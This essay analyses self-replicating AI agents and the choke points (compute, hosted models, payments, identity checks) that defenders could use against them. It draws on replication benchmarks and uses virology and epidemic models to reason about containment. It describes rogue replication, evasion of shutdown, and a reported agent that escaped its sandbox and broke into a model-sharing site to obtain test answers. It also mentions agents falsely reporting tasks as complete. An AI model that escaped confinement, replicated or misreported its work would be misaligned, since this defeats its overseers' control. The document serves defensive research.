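# Choke points for self-replicating AI agents: compute, models, money and people

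## What a self-replicating AI agent is and what it cannot supply for itself

A self-replicating AI agent, or replicator, is software, built around a language model, that can set up working copies of itself, each of which can do the same. The most similar older program is the computer worm, which spreads from machine to machine over a network. A worm uses a fixed set of methods and runs on almost any computer. A replicator can work out a new approach for each machine it reaches, which makes it harder to stop, but most versions need expensive hardware to run, which makes them easier to stop.

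Populations of agents are more of a concern than single copies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term rogue replication for the case where an agent, or a small set of agents, becomes able to copy itself, secure computing power and evade shutdown. The resulting population sustains itself, outlives its original task and keeps running without authorisation. The organisation that launched the first agent may still be held responsible for what the copies do. Whether the population grows depends on the replication number, or R, which is the average number of working copies that one copy produces before somebody removes it. When R is below 1, the population shrinks. Epidemiologists use an equivalent figure for diseases, called the reproduction number.

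No replicator is self-sufficient, however. Software can move files and write more software, but it cannot manufacture a graphics processor, generate electricity or issue itself a passport. It needs machines to run on and a model to run. It often also needs money, and sometimes a person who will let it use their name or do an errand for it. Each of these is a dependency, meaning something the replicator must get from others. A host is a machine, service or person that the replicator uses to run or copy itself.

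### What a copy consists of

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built some early agents and described the loop they run in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. An ordinary program sends the model a prompt that contains a goal and a list of permitted actions. The model returns text that names the next action. The program carries out that action on a computer, adds the result to the prompt and sends it back, repeating this until the task ends or the agent gets stuck. Kinniment and colleagues called this program scaffolding; it is also called a harness. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and does nothing until a computer runs it. Running the model is called inference.

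Copying an agent takes more than copying its model weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a replica as complete only if it has the weights, the application code and the runtime environment, which is the supporting software that lets the other two run. The copy also needs the agent's instructions. When Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, had a model copy itself along a chain of machines, each copy passed the original prompt on to the next. The weights take up by far the most space, at about 119 gigabytes for the largest model in those experiments, while a prompt may be a page of text.

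A copy also needs passwords and account details, which are easy to overlook. In the 2023 tests, agents could hand parts of a task to subagents that started with a blank history. Kinniment and colleagues noticed that the messages between them often left out credentials the subagent needed. Without those credentials, a copy can have all the software it needs and still be unable to use anything its parent had access to.

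Air and colleagues counted a replication as successful once the new model answered requests. For chains of replication, they applied a stricter test that required the new copy to attack another machine. Only the stricter test matters for a population, because a copy that answers questions but never copies itself again adds nothing to further growth. A finished copy has its own weights on a separate machine, so its software no longer needs its parent or a model provider. Air and colleagues describe such a copy as having "no external dependencies", but it still runs on a computer that belongs to somebody, uses that person's electricity and stops when they wipe the disk.

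### Four kinds of replicator

Replicators differ in how much of this they carry with them and how much they leave to somebody else.

A stolen-machine replicator, the kind that Air and colleagues tested, carries its own weights and installs them on computers that it breaks into. It has no bills to pay and no customer checks to pass. But the target must have enough graphics memory to run the model, which rules out most computers on the internet, and the owner has a strong reason to remove it.

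A renting replicator also carries its own weights, but it rents its machines, paying with money it earns through work or crime. The company that rents out the computers sees it as a customer and won't try to evict it as long as it pays. The replicator therefore needs a steady income and a way to move money, and it often has to pass an identity check, in which the provider verifies that a customer is a real, named person or firm.

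A hosted-model replicator copies only its prompts, harness and files, not model weights. It gets its inference from a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers and which customers reach through an account. Copying is very easy because the files are small and almost any computer can run a harness, but every step each copy takes passes through the provider. All four agents in the 2023 tests were built this way. They were programs that called GPT-4 or Claude over the internet, and one of their test tasks was to write another such program.

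A user-carried replicator has even less. It is a text that, when included in a chatbot conversation, causes the model to produce output that leads the user to paste the text elsewhere, much as a chain letter gets its readers to send it on. The user supplies the device, the account and the labour. Whether this counts as an agent is debatable, since nothing runs between conversations, but it reproduces without stealing or renting anything.

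These kinds are not sharply separated. Air and colleagues mention a 2024 demonstration by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi of a prompt that spreads between applications by itself, which they class as a different threat from a model that copies itself. For the purpose of shutting it down, it belongs with the hosted-model replicators, because it stops when the models behind those applications stop responding to it. An agent can also change kind. The Claude and GPT agents in the 2026 experiments had no access to their own weights, so the experimenters had them install an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The result is a working replicator, but it runs on a different model from its parent and may be less capable.

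### From "autonomous replication and adaptation" to rogue replication

The modern form of the idea dates from July 2023. In that month, according to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the non-profit METR, then known as ARC Evals, proposed "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, as a threat to study. Kinniment and colleagues, who worked there, said that a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

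- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from cybercrime
- turn that income, or anything else it has, into more computing power
- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself
- recognise that a strategy has failed and adopt another

The group deliberately left an agent's ability to steal its own weights from its developer off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if the weights had already leaked or been stolen, since the agent would then have no need to escape. They cared about the threshold because agents that crossed it would be hard to evaluate as well as hard to control. A developer can test one copy of a model to estimate what it might do, but it is much harder to estimate what thousands or millions of copies might do over years, when they can spend money to multiply, fine-tune themselves and build better harnesses. Even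 crude crimes like blackmail could do great harm at that scale.

They then gave four agents twelve tasks that they considered easier than ARA itself. Of the 48 runs, 9 succeeded. Every agent could find a password in a file system, and some could make a phone call through an online service or look up a fact. No agent set up a small open-weight model on a rented server, although one got partway. Another task was to make sure the agent's harness would restart after a crash. One agent issued a command that would have shut down its real harness if that had been running on the same machine.

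Agents often failed to open accounts with services such as email providers, so the experimenters supplied the accounts for most tasks. In one run where an agent had to find its own web hosting, a security check deterred it at the first company, and it got stuck in a loop on the second company's sign-up page. The group concluded that these agents were far from capable of ARA, but warned that the result gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

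METR returned to the subject in November 2024 with *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. According to Air and colleagues' summary, the paper treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. A model would first have to escape from the people who control it. Its copies would then have to gain machines faster than they lose them, and the population would have to survive attempts to remove it. METR found no decisive barrier to this.

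Related literature suggests why a decisive barrier would be hard to find. Weights can enter circulation through theft, leaks or open release, and an agent that loses one source of income can look for another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that no party has the authority to shut down copies on every system where they might run. But a barrier can be useful without being decisive, because defenders only need to bring R below 1 to shrink a population. Several imperfect barriers together might do that even if no single one could.

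METR nevertheless gave the threat lower priority, and Air and colleagues trace a similar shift in company policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, at first listed autonomous replication among the triggers for a stricter tier of safeguards. The 2024 version demoted it to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require that tier, and the 2026 version dropped it from the tier's thresholds. OpenAI moved it from a tracked category to a research category, so it no longer delays a release.

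One argument for this lower rank is that replication takes little skill. Many people can rent a server and install software on it, whereas the worst outcomes require expert skill in, say, biology or hacking, which a developer can test for directly. Copies of a model without that expertise would be mostly a nuisance, and a model that has it should alarm the developer whether or not it can replicate. The argument seems sound for choosing which test should trigger safeguards. But it doesn't help much once copies are loose, and it overlooks the earlier point that many copies with modest skills can cause serious harm.

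*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), by contrast, calls autonomous replication an existential risk. It treated the risk as less immediate because models could not yet complete long enough tasks. GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, while the paper put the threshold for replication at weeks. However, more recent METR measurements, cited by Air and colleagues, show the length doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 2 hours and 17 minutes to a 40-hour working week in under a year and a half.

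### RepliBench: replication in parts

The most detailed attempt to take replication apart came in 2025 from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI's *RepliBench* adapts fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering in which one starts from an outcome and works back to everything it requires. The analysis arrived at four capabilities:

- obtaining resources, meaning the money or computing power to run new copies
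- obtaining weights, by extracting them from the place where the developer keeps them
- replicating onto compute, meaning deployment on new machines
- persistence, meaning continued access to those machines and avoidance of renewed human control

Unlike the 2023 ARA list, this one puts money and machines under one heading, includes the theft of weights, and lists survival separately. AISI divided the four capabilities into 20 families of tasks, with 86 tasks in all (its announcement also gives the number as 65). It tested seven leading models on them in closed environments with simulated banks, cloud companies and other services.

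The best model met AISI's standard on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest variants. To meet it, a model needed a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a success rate of about 7% per attempt is enough. This lenient standard may be right for a step that an agent can repeat without being noticed, but it is too lenient for a step where each failure leaves a record with a provider, as a failed identity check would.

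The models did well on tasks with a clear interface. They could navigate cloud companies' websites, choose a machine of suitable size and handle cryptocurrency, and they had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed the identity-check task completely, struggled to set up robust and lasting deployments from scratch, and could not get weights past the more realistic defences. AISI judged that models would have trouble reaching the ordinary financial system without human help, though it expected identity-check scores to improve substantially as image generation got better.

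These results are now out of date. Air and colleagues cite later AISI work in which measured self-replication capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In their own 2026 experiments, models hacked simple targets and copied themselves in one sequence. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at replication over the period it studied, so the rise is in what models can do when asked.

Even at the time, the scores could overstate or understate what a model could do. UK AISI claimed that a model that cannot do the individual tasks probably cannot do the whole process, but it expressly did not claim that a model that can do every task can combine them. Models also sometimes failed for reasons other than a lack of ability, such as reporting a task as complete without having taken any action, or refusing to continue after remarking that the environment was a simulation.

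### Breaking in, breaking out and escape

After incidents in 2026, news reports used the phrase "rogue AI" for several different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. As of October 2026, Sourbut judged that the first two had already happened and that the other two were hypothetical but might happen soon.

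Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals and ordinary worms do it every day. Sourbut estimates that this costs trillions of dollars a year, but calls it largely manageable. Breaking out means leaving the environment that was supposed to confine the agent. Both happened in 2026, when OpenAI was testing two models on their ability to exploit known software flaws. According to Scientific American, the agent found an unexpected route out of its supposedly isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get the hidden answers to the test. A commentator in the same article objected to the word "rogue" because the agent had pursued the task it was given and had cheated.

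Full escape goes further than breaking out. An agent that has broken out may operate on other people's computers but still depend on a model on its developer's machines for every decision, so the developer can stop it by switching that model off. An agent has fully escaped only when it runs somewhere its developer cannot reach. This requires either a copy of the weights and a machine to run them on, or access to a model from someone who is unaware of the escape or does not object. Escape is also separate from replication. An escaped agent might never copy itself, and a replicator built on an open-weight model does not need to escape, because anyone can start one at home.

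### Choke points, detection and containment

A choke point is a dependency that defenders can watch or close to find or stop many copies at once. Every stolen-machine replicator depends on a server, but that dependency is not a choke point if a thousand copies run on servers with a thousand different owners, because each owner can remove only one. A thousand hosted-model replicators that share one provider are much more vulnerable, because the provider could stop many of them at once. A choke point is durable if it still works after replicators have had time to look for a replacement. Many choke points are not durable. For example, an agent that loses its hosted model might switch to an open-weight one if it can find a machine big enough to run it.

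Detection means learning that copies exist and where they are, while containment means keeping them from running or from making more. The transfer of a hundred gigabytes of weights is a good signal for detection, but Air and colleagues note that such transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, so a network operator could hardly block them all. A provider that closes an account contains every copy that depended on it, even if nobody learns which computers held the harness. A takedown, which is a coordinated removal of the machines, accounts or addresses that a population uses, usually requires detection first, because copies that defenders miss can start the growth again.

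This is also where some general statements about replicators go too far. *The AI Risk Spectrum* holds that once an AI can replicate reliably, monitoring its calls to a provider and shutting down servers become ineffective, and Air and colleagues write that a replicating population has "no single off switch". Both describe agents that carry their own weights. An agent that relies on a hosted model has something close to an off switch for as long as it cannot change providers, and it is in the provider's hands. The four kinds need different things from their hosts:

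| Kind of replicator | Machines | Model | Money | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen-machine | Other people's computers with enough graphics memory | Own weights, copied or downloaded | Little or none | None willing; owners are victims |
| Renting | Rented computers with enough graphics memory | Own weights, copied or downloaded | Steady income and a way to pay | Often someone to lend a name or an account |
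| Hosted-model | Almost any computer | An account with a provider | Usage fees, unless someone else's account bears them | Sometimes an account holder |
| User-carried | The users' own devices | The users' own accounts | None; users pay | A willing user for every copy |

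## What virology says about a replicator that needs a host

Viruses are the best-studied replicators that depend on others. A virus particle consists of genes, made of DNA or RNA, inside a protein coat. It cannot make proteins, even those of its own coat, because it has no ribosomes, the structures in a cell that build proteins from genetic instructions. Some giant viruses come close to making proteins without a host. Tupanvirus carries genes for nearly every part of the protein-making system except the ribosome, according to *Why did some viruses evolve to be giants while others did not?* (2026). But none of the giant viruses covered in *20 years of research on giant viruses* (2025) has the genes to build a working ribosome.

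A virus needs a cell's machinery more than an intact cell. *The selfish ribosome* (2026) describes how researchers have produced infectious particles of many viruses without intact cells by supplying the protein-making system and raw materials. A self-replicating AI agent similarly needs a computer that can run its model, whether that computer is in a data centre or a university basement. Shutting down one host therefore hurts the agent only if other suitable computers are hard to find.

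### The virus cycle and its equivalent in an agent

Textbooks divide the life of a virus into steps. This section uses the steps in *Antiviral nanomedicine* (2025), but treats the shedding of the coat as part of entry.

| Step | Virus | Self-replicating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | A surface protein binds to a receptor, a molecule on the outside of the cell | The agent finds a machine or service that could run a copy |
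| Entry | The particle gets inside the cell and sheds its coat | The agent gains access by renting, by using an account or by breaking in |
| Copying | The cell's machinery makes new viral genes and proteins | The agent transfers its harness and instructions, and its weights if it carries them |
| Assembly | Genes and proteins come together as new particles | The harness connects to a model and receives the credentials it needs |
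| Release | The particles leave and reach other cells | The copy starts to run and looks for hosts of its own |

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle for a replicator that rents its machines. The agent saves until it can afford another machine, rents one, sends over its code and settings, and starts a copy that can earn money and replicate in turn.

The analogy between viruses and AI agents is weakest at the copying step. A virus needs a cell mainly to make new viruses out of the cell's materials. Copying an agent is an ordinary file transfer that takes little from the new host except disk space, but running the copy takes much more. An agent therefore depends on its hosts whenever it is doing anything, and defenders can stop it by cutting off a host even when it isn't copying itself. Weights that are stored on a disk but not running are more like a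 virus particle outside a cell, which does nothing until it enters one.

### Deriving the replication number

The standard model of an infection inside one body tracks three quantities: uninfected cells that the virus can enter (T, for target cells), infected cells (I) and free virus particles (V). Hill, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2018), in *Insight into treatment of HIV infection from viral dynamics models*, apply it to HIV, whose targets are a type of immune cell. The model has six rates, given here in the notation of *Systems mapping of HIV-1 infection*:

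- λ is the number of new target cells that the body makes each day
- d is the rate at which target cells die
- β is the infection rate for each pairing of a particle with a target cell
- a is the rate at which infected cells die
- k is the number of particles that one infected cell releases each day
- u is the rate at which free particles disappear

The three quantities then change as follows:

Change in T per day = λ − d·T − β·T·V

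Change in I per day = β·T·V − a·I

Change in V per day = k·I − u·V

The replication number is the average number of cells that one infected cell causes to become infected while nearly all the others are still healthy. Before the infection, the body makes target cells as fast as they die, so there are λ/d of them. An infected cell lives for 1/a days on average and releases k/a particles in that time. Each particle lasts 1/u days and infects β·λ/d cells per day, which comes to β·λ/(d·u) cells in all. Multiplying the particles per cell by the infections per particle gives

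R = λ·β·k / (d·a·u)

Virologists write this starting value as R₀. In an example from Hill and colleagues, an infected cell lives for one day and releases 250 particles. Each particle lasts about an hour and infects 0.012 cells on average, so R₀ is 250 × 0.012, or 3.

An infection spreads and persists if R₀ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. To make a spreading infection die out, a treatment has to prevent more than 1 − 1/R₀ of new infections. Estimates of R₀ for HIV range from 2 to 25, with a median of about 8. A drug would have to prevent more than 87.5% of new infections at an R₀ of 8, and more than 96% at 25. Hill and colleagues put the threshold at 95% or more.

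The formula is useful to defenders because its terms multiply. Halving the supply of target cells has the same effect on R₀ as halving the chance of infection or doubling the rate at which infected cells die. For an agent, these would correspond to fewer suitable machines, harder entry and faster removal, so a defender can work on whichever is easiest to change.

R falls during an infection because the virus uses up its target cells. In the model, this shortage is enough to make the amount of virus peak and then fall, even without an immune response. A replicator that runs on stolen machines might similarly run short of computers with enough graphics memory.

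### The same threshold for agents

According to Qu and colleagues, a lineage of agents persists if it brings new copies online faster than people take copies down. They write this condition as an inequality between two rates and don't mention virology, but the same threshold applies to viruses.

Let s be the number of successful new copies that each running copy starts per day, and r the daily rate at which running copies are lost. A copy then runs for 1/r days on average and starts s/r copies in that time, so R = s/r, which is above 1 exactly when s is greater than r. The virus model reduces to the same two rates if free particles are short-lived, as they are in HIV. In that case r = a and s = β·T·k/u, which is 3 new infections per day in the example above.

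Suppose that each copy of an agent starts 0.4 successful copies a day and that defenders remove running copies at a rate of 0.2 per copy per day. The average copy then lasts five days and starts two others, so R = 2. Defenders can make the population shrink by preventing more than half of new copies, or by more than doubling the removal rate so that the average copy lasts less than two and a half days. They can also combine smaller versions of both measures. Preventing 30% of new copies and removing running copies one and a half times as fast is just enough, because each copy then starts 0.28 others a day and is removed at a rate of 0.3 a day.

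Preventing just enough new copies to bring R below 1 shrinks the population slowly, however. Without intervention, this population doubles about every three and a half days. If defenders prevent 60% of new copies, R falls to 0.8, but the population takes 17 days to halve. If they prevent 90%, it halves in a little over four days. Preventing all new copies is hardly better, because existing ones still disappear at a rate of only 0.2 a day. At that point, defenders gain more by removing existing copies faster.

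R also doesn't measure how fast the population grows. An agent that starts 4 copies a day and loses 2 has the same R of 2, but its numbers double in about eight hours, which leaves much less time to respond.

These are averages, and a population that starts from one copy may die out by chance. If copying and removal happen at random at the rates in the example, a single copy's line has an r/s chance of dying out, or one half. This chance rises in proportion to the removal rate, and *Probability of early infection extinction depends linearly on the virus clearance rate* (2024) reports the same kind of relationship for viruses. The lines of ten independent copies all die out only about once in a thousand tries, so removal works best when there are very few copies.

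This arithmetic rests on two assumptions that may be wrong. The first is that copies disappear one by one. If a thousand copies share a model provider, they may all run undisturbed for months and then stop on the same afternoon, and a replication number measured during those months would not reflect that risk. The second is that every copy is either running or gone. Hill and colleagues explain why this fails for HIV. Drugs can push R₀ below 1 and keep the virus undetectable for years, but it returns when treatment stops because some infected cells lie dormant with the viral genes inside them. A stored set of files that restarts after a takedown would have the same effect.

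### Host dependency factors

The model shows how large a cut defenders need, but only experiments can establish which dependencies are real. In virology, a host dependency factor is a host gene that a virus needs or at least benefits from. Virologists find these genes by switching off one gene at a time in laboratory cells, adding the virus and measuring whether it infects fewer cells.

In 2008 three groups tested most human genes for a role in HIV replication, using siRNA, short pieces of RNA that reduce a gene's output. Bushman, Malani and colleagues (2009) compared the results in *Host Cell Factors in HIV Replication*. The groups had listed 293, 283 and 303 genes, and any two lists shared only 3% to 6% of their genes. Of the 842 different genes listed, 34 were on at least two lists and only 3 were on all three.

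The overlap was still greater than chance would produce, so the screens did detect something. Bushman and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to noise. When they simulated repeats of one screen using its measured error, with two replicates each, only about 150 of the top 300 genes in one run were also in the top 300 of another. The groups had also measured infection at different times, and one had tested only the middle of the virus cycle. If switching off a gene harms the cell, the virus will do badly whether or not it uses that gene, so each group discarded such genes, but the groups used different cutoffs for toxicity.

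Screens also miss real dependencies. All three failed to find PSIP1, a gene that helps HIV insert itself into the cell's DNA, probably because even a small remaining amount of its protein is enough for the virus. Newer screens use CRISPR, which disables a gene outright. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Genome-Wide CRISPR-Cas Screens* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combined five of these and got 3,788 candidate genes. Only 223 had support from at least two studies, and only two, including PSIP1, had support from three.

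The equivalent experiment for an agent would be to remove one resource in a closed test environment and see whether the agent still replicates. The HIV results suggest caution in interpreting such a test. Restricting a service by 80% may have no visible effect, even if cutting it off completely would stop the agent. Redundancy can also hide a dependency. An agent that can pay through either of two services will still replicate when one is removed, but not when both are. Results from one model or environment may also not apply to another.

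Results are more consistent for the broad functions a virus needs than for individual genes. The 2008 screens identified mostly different genes, but each found 21 to 24 genes involved in transport into and out of the cell's nucleus. Similarly, we can safely conclude that an AI replicator needs inference, but it is much harder to show that it needs inference from a particular company.

### Drugs aimed at the virus and drugs aimed at the host

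Most antiviral drugs act on the virus. *Drugs Targeting Sirtuin 2 Exhibit Broad-Spectrum Anti-Infective Activity* (2024) counts 137 approved antivirals, of which only 13 act on the host. Eleven of the 13 are interferons, a family of immune proteins that patients generally tolerate poorly.

A measure against agents can also target either the replicator or its host. A filter that recognises a replicator's prompt or files targets the replicator, while a stricter identity check for everyone who rents a computer targets the host.

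Bayurova, Kostyushev and colleagues (2026) argue for host-targeting drugs in *Broad-acting antivirals*. A virus can often mutate a viral protein to escape a drug that binds to it, but it cannot mutate the cell's genes. To escape a host-targeting drug, it would have to find a way around the host function, which is less likely and takes longer. Such a drug may also work against several unrelated viruses that use the same function. Both advantages seem to carry over to controls on AI agents. An agent that can rewrite its own prompt in seconds still can't change a cloud company's sign-up rules, which apply to every replicator that tries to rent computing power there.

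The drawback of drugs that target the host is toxicity, because the cell also uses whatever the drug blocks. Many viruses rely on furin, an enzyme that cuts their surface proteins into working form, but furin also processes more than 500 human proteins, and laboratory models that lack it die. Strict rules for renting computers would likewise burden mostly legitimate customers, who vastly outnumber replicators.

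Host-targeting drugs can also fail without any adaptation by the virus. One group blocks an enzyme that cells use to make pyrimidines, which are building blocks of RNA. These drugs suppressed a wide range of viruses in cell cultures, but none of the several tested in clinical trials during the COVID-19 pandemic helped patients. Bayurova and colleagues suggest that cells made up for the shortage by recycling pyrimidines they already had. Similarly, a market could restore an agent's access to a service without any adaptation by the agent, for example if a reseller offers access after the service has blocked the agent.

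Drug toxicity is a smaller problem when the body has several ways to do a job and the virus uses only one of them, according to *Extending the Targets for Coronavirus Antivirals Beyond That of Approved Drugs* (2026). Similarly, a good choke point for AI agents is something that a replicator can't replace but legitimate users can.

### CCR5 and the escape through CXCR4

HIV seemed to offer a target of this kind. To enter a cell, the virus binds to a receptor called CD4 and then to a second one, usually CCR5 but sometimes CXCR4. About 1% of people of European descent inherit two broken copies of the CCR5 gene. They are almost completely resistant to HIV that uses CCR5, but more vulnerable to severe West Nile virus disease. Iqbal, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *CCR5 as a Therapeutic Target in HIV Disease*, describe two patients, in Berlin and London, whose HIV went into long-term remission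 after they received stem cells from donors with this mutation.

The drug maraviroc has a similar effect to the mutation. It binds inside CCR5 and changes the receptor's shape so that the virus can no longer use it. Two trials compared maraviroc with a placebo in patients who had already been through several other treatments, and all the patients also received older drugs. Across both trials, 46% of patients on maraviroc had their virus under control after 48 weeks, compared with 17% of those on placebo.

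*Incidence of CXCR4 tropism and CCR5-tropic resistance in treatment-experienced participants receiving maraviroc* (Jubb, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) examined how the virus escaped the drug in the other patients. The study covered 574 people on maraviroc, excluding anyone in whom a sensitive test had detected CXCR4-using virus beforehand. By the end, 75 of them had virus that used CXCR4. Treatment failed in another 87 whose virus still used CCR5, and in 26 of these the virus had become able to use CCR5 with the drug attached. On placebo, only 7 of the 113 people with enough virus to test had CXCR4-using virus.

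Iqbal and colleagues explain that most of the CXCR4 escapes came from a small minority of CXCR4-using virus that the patient already had, rather than from a new mutation. This minority took over once the drug held back the rest. The test for selecting trial patients could miss such a minority if it made up less than 5% to 10% of the virus, according to *Clonal analysis of HIV-1 genotype and function associated with virologic failure*. Yet *HIV-1 Tropism Testing in Subjects Achieving Undetectable HIV-1 RNA* notes that as little as 2% raised the risk of failure. Doctors now test which receptor a patient's virus uses before they prescribe maraviroc. Similarly, defenders could find out which other hosts a population of agents already uses before they close one.

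Blocking CXCR4 as well is difficult because blood stem cells need it to settle in the bone marrow. Iqbal and colleagues therefore consider it unsafe to remove the receptor from these cells. The virus's alternative route thus depends on a receptor that the body needs. Defenders would face the same problem if a replicator lost a marginal hosting company and moved to one that half the economy relies on.

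Maraviroc, which blocks the host receptor CCR5, complicates the general claim that drugs aimed at the host face less resistance. Iqbal and colleagues rate its barrier to resistance below that of the newer integrase inhibitors, which block a viral enzyme. Resistance depends on whether the virus has a substitute for the blocked host protein, and HIV could use CXCR4 instead of CCR5. The strength of the other drugs a patient took also mattered, which is one reason doctors treat HIV with combinations. Among the 392 patients whose companion drugs Jubb and colleagues could score, 45 of the 48 treatment failures with CXCR4-using virus and all 18 cases of maraviroc resistance occurred in people taking weaker companion drugs.

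Some treatment failures apparently came from missed doses rather than resistance. In 53 of the 87 patients whose treatment failed with CCR5-using virus, maraviroc still worked against the virus in the laboratory. The researchers had drug measurements for 29 such patients, and 15 showed signs of not taking their pills reliably. Similarly, if providers enforce a choke point only some of the time, it could look as though replicators had found a way around it.

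### Epidemic models of computer viruses

The calculations so far assume that every copy can reach every host equally easily, but real networks are uneven. Computer scientists had begun to allow for this by 1991, when Kephart and White adapted models of disease to computer viruses, according to *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007). They represented machines as points and possible paths of infection as randomly placed arrows between them.

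In models of this general type, a virus dies out if its spreading rate, relative to the rate at which owners clean their machines, is below a threshold. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), noticed that real computer viruses did not fit. They studied records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000. Most vanished within two months, but the survivors persisted at very low levels, with typical lifetimes of 6 to 14 months, even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. In a model with a threshold, a virus persists at a very low level only if its spreading rate is just above the threshold, which was hard to believe of so many different viruses.

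Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani attributed this to the shape of the network. In a scale-free network, most machines have few links, but a small number, called hubs, have very many. A hub catches the virus easily and passes it to many other machines, so the infection can survive among hubs even when it would die out among ordinary machines. They found that in a very large network of this kind the threshold falls to zero, so even a slow virus persists.

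Even if a zero threshold keeps defenders from pushing R below 1 and eliminating a virus, they can still make it rare, because a slow virus persists at a very low level. In the model, if x is the infection rate divided by the cure rate and each new machine joins the network with m links, the infected share of machines is roughly 2e^(−1/(m·x)) when x is small. With three links and an x of 0.1, about 7% of machines are infected. Halving x to 0.05 reduces that to about a quarter of one percent.

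Later work also weakened the result. *The Spread of Viruses and Bugs in Self Organizing Networks* (2011) points out that any finite network does have a threshold. Eguíluz and Klemm, in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks* (2002), found that networks are better protected if machines form tight clusters, as they do on the internet. The virus's reliance on hubs also makes it easier to stop. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* cites a model of a growing network in which immunising 20% of the hubs was enough to prevent infection.

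These models fit a stolen-machine replicator best, especially one that spreads through existing connections such as shared passwords. Only experiments can show how fast an AI worm spreads, however. The models fit a hosted-model replicator less well, because its provider is a kind of hub that keeps copies running but doesn't spread the infection.

### Where the analogy fails

The most important difference between viruses and AI agents is that viruses don't plan. HIV adapts quickly because it replicates in such large numbers. Hill and colleagues estimate that it infects around a billion cells a day in an untreated patient and produces a new mutation in about every third infection. Nearly all of these mutations are useless, and the virus has no way to aim for a useful one. A single agent that is refused an account can read the rejection message, work out the reason, and try something else the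 same day. Qu and colleagues describe the fully developed form of this kind of adaptation as a loop in which the agent monitors its results, proposes a change to its own code or strategy, tests it, and reverts it if the results get worse.

Resistance in a virus has to arise in a particle and then spread through its descendants, but an agent can change its method while running and, if copies communicate, send the new method to others already running. Defenders therefore can't count on resistance spreading slowly, as it does when a drug leaves only a rare viral variant alive. R may be 0.8 in the week after a provider tightens its rules and back above 1 the week after, so how long a control keeps working matters more for agents than a single measurement of R would suggest.

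Planning also has drawbacks. Qu and colleagues point out that agents that modify themselves can break things that used to work, and that small errors build up over long tasks. A virus particle has no long task to complete, whereas an agent that has to find a new host, a new way to pay and a new model in the same week has many chances to fail. A measure that forces an agent to adapt may therefore slow it down even if the agent eventually succeeds.

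A virus gets everything it needs from one cell, while an agent may get its machine from one company, its model from another and its money from a third. If a new copy needs all three, its chance of starting is the product of its chances of getting each, so halving any one of them halves R. But the agent may have alternatives for each need. Suppose it can get a machine in two independent ways, each of which works half the time, so that it gets one 75% of the time. Closing one way lowers this to 50%, which would reduce an R of 2 to about 1.3, and the population would still grow.

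Finally, an infected cell gets nothing from the virus and often dies of it, so the body benefits from fighting the infection. A company that rents a computer to an agent has less reason to remove the agent, because it earns money from the rental.

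## What ecology says about a species that needs partners

Ecologists classify relationships between species by who gains. In parasitism, one species gains at the other's expense, as a virus does when it infects a cell. In mutualism, both gain, as when a bee feeds on a flower's nectar and carries its pollen. A replicator can have either kind of relationship with its hosts, often depending on whether it pays them. An agent that rents a server with money it has earned is a mutualist of the hosting company. It is a parasite if it uses a stolen card and the bank reverses the charge, because the company has then supplied the server for nothing.

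This difference determines whether the host will help defenders. Unlike the owner of a hacked computer, a paid partner may even protect the replicator. Ants, for example, guard aphids from predators in return for the sugary liquid that aphids excrete. *Ecological theory of mutualism* (Hale and Valdovinos, 2021) lists protection among the four main types of mutualism, along with pollination, seed dispersal and the exchange of resources. A hosting company can protect an agent just by answering complaints slowly or not asking who its customer is.

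Species also differ in how much they need their partners. An obligate mutualist cannot survive or reproduce without its partner, while a facultative one benefits from the partner but can manage alone. The need may be one-sided. A replicator cannot do without computing power, but losing one customer would barely affect a large cloud company. How broadly we define the partner also matters, since a replicator that must have a computer may not need one from any particular owner.

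### Pines without their fungi

Plants introduced to a new region can arrive without the partners they need. Richardson, Allsopp and colleagues (2000) reviewed the evidence in *Plant invasions* and found that a lack of pollinators rarely holds introduced plants back, because most of them can use local insects and birds that visit many kinds of flower. Pines, however, need ectomycorrhizal fungi, which grow around their roots and supply them with nutrients, and a lack of suitable fungi was a major barrier to their spread in parts of the southern hemisphere.

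Nuñez, Horton and Simberloff (2008), in *Lack of mutualisms as barrier for Pinaceae invasion*, studied whether a lack of fungal partners limited the spread of foreign trees on Isla Victoria, an island in an Argentine lake. Foresters had introduced 135 foreign tree species there about 80 years earlier, many of them from the pine family. Only a few became invasive, and these were dense only near the plantations. In a greenhouse, the researchers grew seedlings in soil from far from the plantations and added fungi to some of the pots. The seedlings with added fungi grew three times as much as those without. Among seedlings without added fungi, four times as many had fungi on their roots in soil from near the plantations as in soil from farther away, and the nearer soil produced five times as many fungal species. Field experiments agreed with the greenhouse results.

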